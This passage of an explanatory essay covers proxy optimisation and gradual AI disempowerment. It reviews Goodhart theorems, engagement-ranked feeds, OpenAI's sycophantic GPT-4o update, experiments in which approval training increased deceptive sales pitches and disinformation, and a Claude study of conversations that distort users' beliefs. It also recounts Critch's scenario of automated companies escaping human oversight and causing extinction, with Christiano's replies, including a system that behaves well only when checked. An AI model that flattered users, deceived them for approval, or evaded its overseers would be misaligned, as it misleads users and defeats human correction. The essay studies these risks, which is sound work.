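Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a target that people value but that isn't all they value. The target in the earlier police example, a low number of reported crimes, is different because residents don't value it for its own sake. Neth points out that the first theorem still applies, since its proof requires only that the proxy rise with whatever it measures. The system would still take resources from everything else, including real crime prevention. As before, whether this leaves people worse off depends on the floors and on what they started with.

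### Two remedies

One remedy is to make the AI hold every unmentioned attribute steady. If the scheduler had to keep two officers on burglaries, it would stop at (8, 2). Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the mentioned attributes as the person does. But the AI has to protect many things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to get around this by penalising any large change to the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

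The other remedy is to keep updating the goal. At (8, 2), an additional officer is worth roughly 1/8 on emergency calls and 1/2 on burglaries, so the city should now tell the scheduler to raise *y*, and stop it when the division reaches five and five. In general, the person should always name the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works for small enough steps, on several conditions:

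- The AI must not waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.
- The person must know which attributes currently matter most.
- The AI must change the world slowly compared with how fast people can react.
- It must not interfere when people change its goal.

Either remedy improves on the starting point, but neither is sure to reach the best state. The paper shows that a combination of the two is sure to reach it if, at each step, the AI trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. The proof also assumes that utility is concave and cost is convex, which rules out increasing returns.

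Neth objects that these remedies assume away the original problem. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, but to update the goal as the proof requires, they would have to measure any attribute that might become important and know how much it contributed to true utility.

He prefers a more modest rule, which is to stop when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. People only need to know whether life is improving or deteriorating, though even that can be hard. The damage might appear years later, and people might blame the AI for a decline caused by a natural disaster or a hostile rival. They must also be able to switch the system off, but a government might have legal reasons to keep pursuing a target that had stopped working.

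### Results from 2025 and 2026

A goal can include every attribute and still be dangerous. Suppose the city gives the scheduler the goal 99 ln *x* + ln *y*, which rewards both kinds of police work but gets their relative importance wrong. This goal reaches its maximum at (9.9, 0.1), the same bad state as before.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. A state is *efficient* if raising one attribute always requires lowering another. When the possible states are bounded, a proxy that rises with every attribute but still drives utility down to a given level η exists if and only if at least one efficient state has utility of η or lower. One example is a restaurant agent with accurate data on how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Some goals that reward both would lead it to sacrifice satisfaction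 completely. The theorem shows that such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a safe goal for a highly capable agent must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what the designer wants. The result applies to an agent that receives a fixed goal in advance and judges only outcomes. Here *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and *D* grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. In a complex world *p* is tiny, because any one detailed outcome will probably be beyond the agent's reach. The designer must therefore specify many safe outcomes, so that the agent has others to fall back on. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that one outcome might take terabytes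 to describe, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. That is unrealistic, since someone who hates one blackout will probably hate the next. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as independent. I expect real goals to need much less information than the bound implies, though the result doesn't establish how much less.

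The same paper also shows that limited optimisation can help. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy does better than a harmless default policy if the agent stays close enough to that default. This requires only that the default policies sometimes differ in quality. The paper leaves open whether continual updates to the goal would prevent catastrophe.

Statistical work also finds that optimizing a proxy doesn't always fail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal, especially on how often that gap is extremely large. As extremely large gaps become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, selecting for a high proxy score first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a case in which the proxy remains informative however strongly anyone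 optimizes for it, and the goal rises to its maximum.

### From one optimiser to a society

Societies contain many people who want different things and many organisations pursuing different targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining people's preferences to future work, and Neth notes that the model includes no strategic interaction.

The argument about shared resources extends most easily to competing organisations. Suppose a video site, a games company and a shopping app all compete for people's evenings, and none of them measures sleep. Each can gain if people sleep an hour less, and competition strengthens that incentive. If every powerful organisation leaves the same attribute out of its goals, having many organisations doesn't protect that attribute.

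But organisations often omit different things. The police scheduler ignores burglaries, while an insurer that pays burglary claims has a strong reason to fund detectives. The outcome then depends on how much power each has, which the model doesn't represent. Neth suggests thinking of attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where those left out of the goal have no representative. A society might provide representatives for some of them, for example by creating an agency with its own money and legal powers. Neth also allows that an optimiser may lack the control to push everything else to its minimum, though he thinks it unwise to rely on that.

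Competition between flawed AI systems can produce good results. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who takes advice from several systems, none of which shares her goals. Suppose a doctor consults AI advisers from rival drug companies, and each promotes good treatment but favours its own company's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out when averaged. The doctor can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser if some weighted combination of the advisers' goals is close to her own. This is the main condition, and others concern what the advisers know and how she uses them. In tests with survey data, combinations of language models' answers matched people's opinions better than any single model's answers did.

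This condition fails if every system omits the same attribute, because no weighted combination can put it back. The doctor also makes the final decision herself, whereas in Christiano's scenario AI systems increasingly act on people's behalf. The result protects the user, not other people her choices affect. It is a reason to expect that a competitive market in AI advice could serve its customers well, but it has little bearing on automated companies competing for land or energy.

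Societies also have versions of the two remedies. A minimum wage or a limit on pollution works like a raised floor, and voters, courts and regulators regularly update the goals of institutions. The theorem applies to a fixed goal, so it doesn't show that a society able to correct its targets will decline. To conclude that, one also has to argue that AI systems will change the world faster than people can respond, or that the organisations profiting from a bad target will stop anyone from changing it.

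## Feeds and chatbots optimised for approval

When Christiano published his scenario in 2019, critics asked why its effects weren't already visible. Social media feeds and chatbots are now good places to look for them. Companies tune both to measures they can collect within seconds, such as clicks and thumbs-up ratings. Users may care more about being well informed or having close friends, but these change slowly and companies rarely have data on them.

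### What a feed maximises and what users want

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed that put the newest tweets first. They may have stayed longer because they valued the tweets they saw, or only because they couldn't ignore them.

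In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to tell these apart. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, each of whom installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the users how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

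The algorithm picked tweets that were angrier than those in the newest-first feed by 0.47 standard deviations, based on the spread of answers for the newest-first feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility between political camps (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17).

Even so, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the newest-first feed only for political tweets, also by a small margin (0.18 standard deviations). Engagement was therefore a marginally useful proxy for users' preferences across all tweets, but a harmful one for political tweets. A company that looked only at the overall rating would have concluded that its ranking worked.

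Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but largely because it dropped tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So what people say they want is also a proxy, and a society that cares about tolerance might not like the result. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the user's own side. This worked on about twenty tweets per person, but a platform would have to choose from vastly more.

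The study captured a single moment, and its users were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. It also can't show whether the bad feelings last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. But it couldn't detect what happens when everyone who posts on a platform learns that angry posts spread further.

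Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites. These findings weaken the earlier suspicion, shared by many people, that its recommendations led viewers to ever more extreme videos. There is better evidence that ranking changes what people see than that it changes what they believe.

### Staying on an app you would pay to abolish

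*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students that casts doubt on the inference that people who keep using a feed are better off for it. Economists usually infer this, since anyone who dislikes a feed can stop using it.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. They would later draw a random amount and offer it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it. Someone who needed $40 but claimed to need $80 could therefore miss an offer of $60, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

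The researchers then asked students to answer the same question assuming that the other participants at the university would also be asked to deactivate their accounts. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to leave together.

| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
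| Payment needed if others also get an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

If we value the average TikTok user's present situation at zero, quitting alone is worth −$55 and a campus without TikTok is worth +$24. Being the only student without the app is therefore about $79 worse than nobody having it. Each new user adds a little to the pressure on those who haven't joined. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something to get everyone else off it. Users who stayed on an app they wished didn't exist most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason (40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram).

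When the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, which suggests that the students weren't just complaining about technology in general.

The size of the loss is less certain. The plan for everyone to leave depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that the Instagram group put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Students who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the apps, so doubts about recruitment probably didn't create the result. However, only 33% of TikTok users said outright that they would prefer a world without the app, compared with the 60% whose choices implied it. The amounts also reflect students' expectations, which may differ from how they would have felt after four weeks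 offline.

This kind of trap doesn't require AI, so it would be a mistake to blame the students' whole loss on ranking algorithms. In a separate survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves said they would rather live in a world without any of those brands.

The experiment suggests that customers leaving a company is a less reliable form of corrective feedback than it seems. Each of these students would lose by leaving alone, and the company would count them all as satisfied users. They might still be able to leave together, through a campus agreement or a law. Bursztyn and colleagues particularly favour restricting design features that make non-users feel left out.

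### Chatbots trained to please

Chatbot companies can ask users directly whether they liked an answer. Optimising for this approval encourages *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. A student who shows a chatbot a weak essay may well prefer "this is superb" to a list of faults, then change their mind when the essay gets a poor grade.

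In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

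OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the test results and the users' response.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about a day. The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems of this kind even when user tests looked good.

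In this case, OpenAI gave more weight to a proxy for its users' interests and got a worse product, much as Christiano had predicted. The company's tests with users relied on similar measures and missed the problem. But OpenAI noticed within two days and reversed the change within about four, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions can't correct themselves. It helped that the flattery was blatant and that the previous version was still available. If a chatbot were only slightly too agreeable for years, nobody would have such an obvious reason to intervene. The only account of the causes is also OpenAI's own, and the company gave no figures for how much each signal contributed or how many people were harmed.

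El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied training for approval under controlled conditions. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

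The trained models usually won more often. For example, after the second kind of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56% of the time. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems. The table shows how often it found them before and after the second kind of training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
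| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story gave the toll as at least 78.

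Most of the changes are modest in absolute terms. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can sound alarming when the starting rate is low. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

Llama's posts were an exception. After training, they attracted more engagement and contained less disinformation, so a model can learn to please an audience without learning to lie to it. The results also don't show that the falsehoods caused the extra wins. El and Zou showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive to humans, but not that humans rewarded the deceptive ones. Both models were also far smaller than the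 leading systems at the time, and real sellers face refunds, bad reviews and consumer law, none of which the simulated customers could impose.

### Handing judgement to a chatbot

People can also come to rely on a chatbot in ways they later regret. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

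They describe a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland, or distort their values by pressuring them into thinking that economic needs should always come first. Their actions would be distorted if the person asked the chatbot to write their comment to the planning office and submitted something that doesn't reflect their view.

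The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. They had the model Claude Opus 4.5 rate it as none, mild, moderate or severe. A chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would be a severe case for beliefs. A user trusting only the chatbot's moral guidance would be a severe case for values, and a user handing it decisions across many parts of life would be a severe case for actions.

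Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values and actions was rarer, but the rates were still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases were much more common when people discussed personal matters. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but less than 1% of those on software development. Software development accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

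Even a rare problem can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if the rate they found applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to leave the user with distorted beliefs. Applying the same rate is a large assumption, because other chatbots behave differently and attract different users.

In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so.

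Distorted beliefs usually developed when a user voiced a suspicion, Claude endorsed it, and the user built a larger theory on the endorsement. Claude seldom invented anything. Users also asked outright for moral verdicts on their partners and for complete scripts of what to say, and they rarely objected to what they got. They played some part in the outcome themselves, and some may have wanted someone else to decide.

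These numbers are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that measure a model that rated a mild case as moderate still counted as agreeing. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked for a script later managed without one.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it took several months, so the releases alone can't explain it. It also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of it. The mix of people leaving ratings may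 have changed too. For example, if better models led fewer users to complain about broken code, a larger share of the ratings would come from personal conversations. Signs of actual harm rose in mid-2025 but had fallen again by the end of the period. The data don't establish that Claude itself became more disempowering.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. When users showed signs of having acted against their values, their ratings fell well below average, since many expressed regret. But when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, their ratings stayed above average. A company that learned from these ratings might eventually stop its chatbot from writing messages that people regret, but it would get no such warning about falsehoods they were happy to believe. Christiano's example of helping Bob decide how to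 vote has the same problem, because Bob can't report an error he hasn't noticed.

Companies don't have to train on raw ratings, however. Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the best using a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from more answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. This suggests that the scoring model lacked users' apparent preference for such answers but did little to screen them out.

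Reliance on AI can also erode skills. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as disempowerment unless the skill helps people to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those judgements. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars loses little while satellite navigation works, but someone who now needs a chatbot to tell whether a friend is treating them badly has lost something much more important. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, suggests that people could learn to resist such dependence by experiencing a chatbot's mistakes in a classroom, though the evidence so far comes from the teacher's informal observations.

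### Companionship and loneliness

Some people use chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and research on the effects has produced conflicting results. Several experiments found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, college students given a companion app designed for wellness had better emotional and general wellbeing afterwards than students who weren't given it.

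Human contact may still work better. In another experiment in the same paper, people exchanged daily texts with either a chatbot or a randomly chosen person, and the chatbot reduced loneliness less. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because those who texted a person had briefly met them first, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Longer use looks less promising. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no clear long-term benefit to psychological health or wellbeing. In one, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no better off. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower wellbeing, because it goes with less human contact. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) likewise reports that companion use is robustly associated with lower wellbeing, especially among people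 who confide in a chatbot often and rely on it more.

An association of this kind has at least two explanations. An AI companion might take up evenings that someone would otherwise spend with friends, or people who are losing their friends might turn to a companion. Both could be true of the same person. This is one reason to give more weight to the randomised trials, which found no lasting benefit, a much less alarming result than lasting harm.

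Averages may also hide large differences between users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* concludes from interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI that the same system can intensify a person's existing emotional state, for better or worse. Thirty interviews can't establish how common each outcome is, but *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) also describes effects that vary with age, attachment style and patterns of use. It summarises earlier research as showing that AI companions can ease loneliness in the moment, while heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people who already have little support.

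A company would have difficulty detecting this combination from its own data. If a lonely man feels better after an hour with his companion app, the app can record a long session and a high rating that same evening. If he has also stopped calling his sister, the app will have no record of it, and the effects may take months to appear. The company could survey users about their friendships every six months, but a competitor that tuned its app to session length would probably hold users' attention better in the meantime.

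### From one user to a whole society

Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition could spread these distortions from individual users to a whole society. People will compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. Suppose two charities raise money by letter. One writes its own letters. The other sends whatever a chatbot drafts, and after a few years its letters no longer reflect what its staff believe. If the second charity raises more because it can send ten times as many letters, it will grow and the first will shrink. If this happened across the economy and culture, a growing share of important work would express values that the people nominally in charge didn't hold.

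The evidence for this is thin. The Claude data provide some evidence about the first step, in which individuals let a chatbot speak for them, but none about whether those individuals then outcompete anyone. Distortion was also rarest in software development, the largest category of use, and most common in private life, where a bad message to a partner does damage without giving anyone a commercial advantage. Politics and culture are more worrying in this respect. About 5% of conversations on society and culture had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and in El and Zou's simulations, training helped campaign messages win more votes but also made them less truthful.

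A society could also lose influence without chatbots misleading anyone. Sharma and colleagues point out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. If a firm replaces its accountants with software that never flatters or deceives, the accountants may understand what has happened and still have no say in what the firm does.

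## Critch's 2021 scenario of companies that no longer need people

In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how competition might lead companies to do without human managers, owners and customers, as well as workers such as accountants. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives several versions of a story in which automated companies come to trade mainly with each other, forming a network he calls the *production web*.

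### How the web forms

In the scenario, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can also direct their staff, so they automate most of their own work, and some companies automate the chief executive too. Companies that keep slower human managers fall behind.

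Automated companies negotiate faster than people do, so they increasingly deal with each other. Companies in a handful of industries end up supplying each other with everything they need. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management assistants. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.

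Goods are cheap and plentiful at this stage. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The courts don't help, because they judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are better off, and consumers seem to be.

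By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people rely on the companies for basic needs, and the companies have fortified their facilities. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy the resources that humans need and machines don't, until people die out.

Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story with a less certain ending in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI. People have to decide when and how to physically stop the companies. In the best case they succeed, but then endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worst case they fight a war against the companies, or die before they can organise a defence.

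### The industries in the diagram

Critch drew a diagram of the web of companies to show how few industries an economy might need to keep running without people. The 2023 version of the story lists materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and logistics, and "precision manufacturing". Roughly, mines and refineries supply materials, freight companies move them, utilities provide electricity, and property and construction companies provide buildings. The precision manufacturers use robots to make almost anything, including the machines the other companies need, so the group can supply itself.

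None of these industries provides people with food, health care or education. Critch and Russell compare the web of companies to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and material from the sea and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. Companies that trade only with each other needn't be harmful, but they would have no commercial reason to protect people.

The diagram shows that such an economy is conceivable, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one. Most of the difficulty is in precision manufacturing, which would presumably have to make computer chips as well as robots.

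### Why it may not matter who does what

Critch's more general idea is the *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to reach the same outcome whichever people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and she soon catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. If you wanted to keep one walker away from the restaurant, persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere might be easier than diverting her alone.

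In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because faster producers expand and slower ones shrink. Suppose two freight companies, Northway and Southway, each carry 500 loads a day. Both use AI to quote prices, but Southway has a manager check every deal for things the software ignores, such as whether a route sends lorries past a school. The check takes an hour, and automated factories prefer instant answers, so Southway loses a tenth of its remaining loads to Northway every month. It carries about 141 a day after one year and about 40 after two, and then its owners sell it to a buyer who drops the check.

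If Northway had been the cautious company, it would have lost its customers instead. If both had kept the check, a newcomer without one could have undercut them. But if the law required a check on every deal, Southway would lose nothing by making one. The two companies might also agree to keep their checks, though Critch points out that antitrust law can obstruct such agreements.

Critch varies his story in a similar way, but every version ends with human extinction. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep proper records, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and grow rich, so stricter countries follow them or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency transform the world in little more than a year.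 They build up to 100,000 free houses a day, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

These variations illustrate the idea well but are weak evidence for it, because Critch chose how each one ends. A reader of the post also objected that he assumes too much efficiency. Large companies can survive for years without making the most profitable choice, and customers may turn against a company that replaces its staff. In the freight example, Southway might keep its business if enough customers cared about the school.

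Critch and Russell place the story under "diffusion of responsibility", the first of six types of risk in their taxonomy, because nobody in particular causes the disaster. The taxonomy sorts risks by who made the technology, whether the makers acted as a group, and whether they expected or intended harm. As a real example, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed that damage.

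Critch doesn't think such processes are always bad, and he supports a proposal to have regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI. He also doesn't want to treat the process as if it had a mind. You can describe the same disaster as the work of many companies, which suggests giving every AI system a strong aversion to pushing people aside, or as the result of competition, which suggests reducing the pressure to produce. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

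### Earlier writings on competition and human values

Other writers had already worried that competition might eliminate the things people value. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined people who copy their minds into computers. To stay competitive, these "uploads" pay specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to run their personal lives. More efficient uploads displace those who prefer to do these things themselves. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. Or its members might stay conscious but spend all their time on dull work and none on friendship, music or play.

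Bostrom distinguished two ways people could lose such a competition. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. He considered both disastrous because most resources would go to things of no value.

He also gave three reasons why people couldn't simply buy protection for the lives they valued. More productive competitors might steal from them or bend the law. People's own values might change over many generations. And even if everyone wanted such lives to continue, each person would have an incentive to let others pay. If competition did lead this way, he thought only a *singleton* could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single highest decision-maker, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance of powerful states. He claimed only that nobody had good grounds for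 ruling out the bad outcome, not that it was likely.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, found the same pattern in many human institutions. Once one competitor gains an advantage by giving up something they all value, the others must give it up too or be outcompeted. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this pessimism depends on people being entirely selfish, and that niceness could win even if people were 95% selfish.

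Alexander came much closer to Critch's story in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive children to football practice. Alexander replaces each of them with an algorithm or a machine, until the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel, and the two could trade and expand forever even if no person wanted either product.

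But Alexander couldn't see why anyone would create such a loop deliberately. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so all of them depend on human demand. People would also still own the companies, even if through many layers of investment funds. He thought a loop might still form by accident, for example if each of a hundred layers of companies served the next one slightly badly. He didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably appear before an automated economy could develop.

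### Christiano's objection

Christiano raised a similar difficulty in the comments under Critch's post. He understood Critch to believe that AI systems would largely do what the companies wanted, because the companies had strong commercial reasons to make them do so. Christiano asked which decisions in the story would, in that case, harm a company's shareholders.

Suppose a company's AI serves its shareholders. The company can automate as thoroughly as any rival, join the same network of trades and reinvest most of its profits, and still pay its shareholders when they want to spend some of their wealth. Competition explains why the company produces so much, but not why it would keep the proceeds from its owners. Human traders also compete and reinvest, and most of what they make eventually becomes something people want.

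Christiano asked the same question about the later stages. In his view, when board members no longer understood their company, an aligned chief executive would explain what was happening and ask for their help. If food and oxygen ran short, he thought aligned systems should work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for factories. He didn't see how the machines could keep meeting their own needs but not those of the people they served.

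A company that spent nothing on people could still grow faster than one that spent money on them, but Christiano thought the difference would be far too small to matter. He estimated that if investors saved 99% of their income on average and you saved 95%, your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through war or insecure property rights, and that people would try to prevent this with treaties.

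The freight example had such a different result because Southway lost 10% of its business every month. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run. He expected the disadvantage to be much larger early on, when companies were racing to automate, but he gave no figure for it.

### Critch's reply

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that treating a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned is dangerous. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The comparison holds only if errors build up uncorrected, so Critch also had to explain why people would stop correcting them.

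In Critch's explanation, a board at first holds regular meetings with its automated chief executive to keep the company's decisions in line with the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all the others to keep their meetings, but a company would be at a competitive disadvantage if its board were the only one to do so. The company drifts away from what its board wants even though the system follows its instructions throughout.

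Christiano replied that such a system is badly misaligned. If it keeps its owners happy with each decision while steadily moving away from what they really want, it is doing what alignment research aims to prevent. The same is true if it behaves well only when someone can check, knowing that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths. An aligned system would return its owners' property when they asked, without daily meetings to make it do so.

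Critch then described two rival societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, some people come to care only about efficient business and make their society more productive. The other society copies them to keep up, and no single change is big enough to alarm either government. Critch thought that the efficiency-minded groups in the two societies would also work together easily, because their goals were simple and similar.

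Christiano doubted this too, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose business. Competition would therefore eliminate the cooperation that Critch's argument required. Critch replied that automated companies might negotiate well enough to find deals that benefited both sides, such as charging each other lower prices. That would explain why they trade so much, but ordinary companies already make such deals while still serving their owners' interests.

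### Alignment or coordination?

Critch accepted that his story describes a failure to bargain. He thought the web of companies could be misaligned with humanity even if each company was aligned well enough that the people dealing with it let it continue. Christiano thought the individual companies were misaligned too. One commenter considered this mostly a difference in wording, but it affected what Critch and Christiano recommended. Critch wanted more new researchers to study cooperation among many people and AI systems, whereas Christiano thought alignment research would usually do more good.

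Another commenter suggested that they were imagining different kinds of meetings between a board and its AI. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it would be only slightly misaligned, and a law requiring such meetings might be enough. But if correcting it took a large fraction of the effort that went into training it, no company would want to do so often, and better alignment methods would be the obvious remedy.

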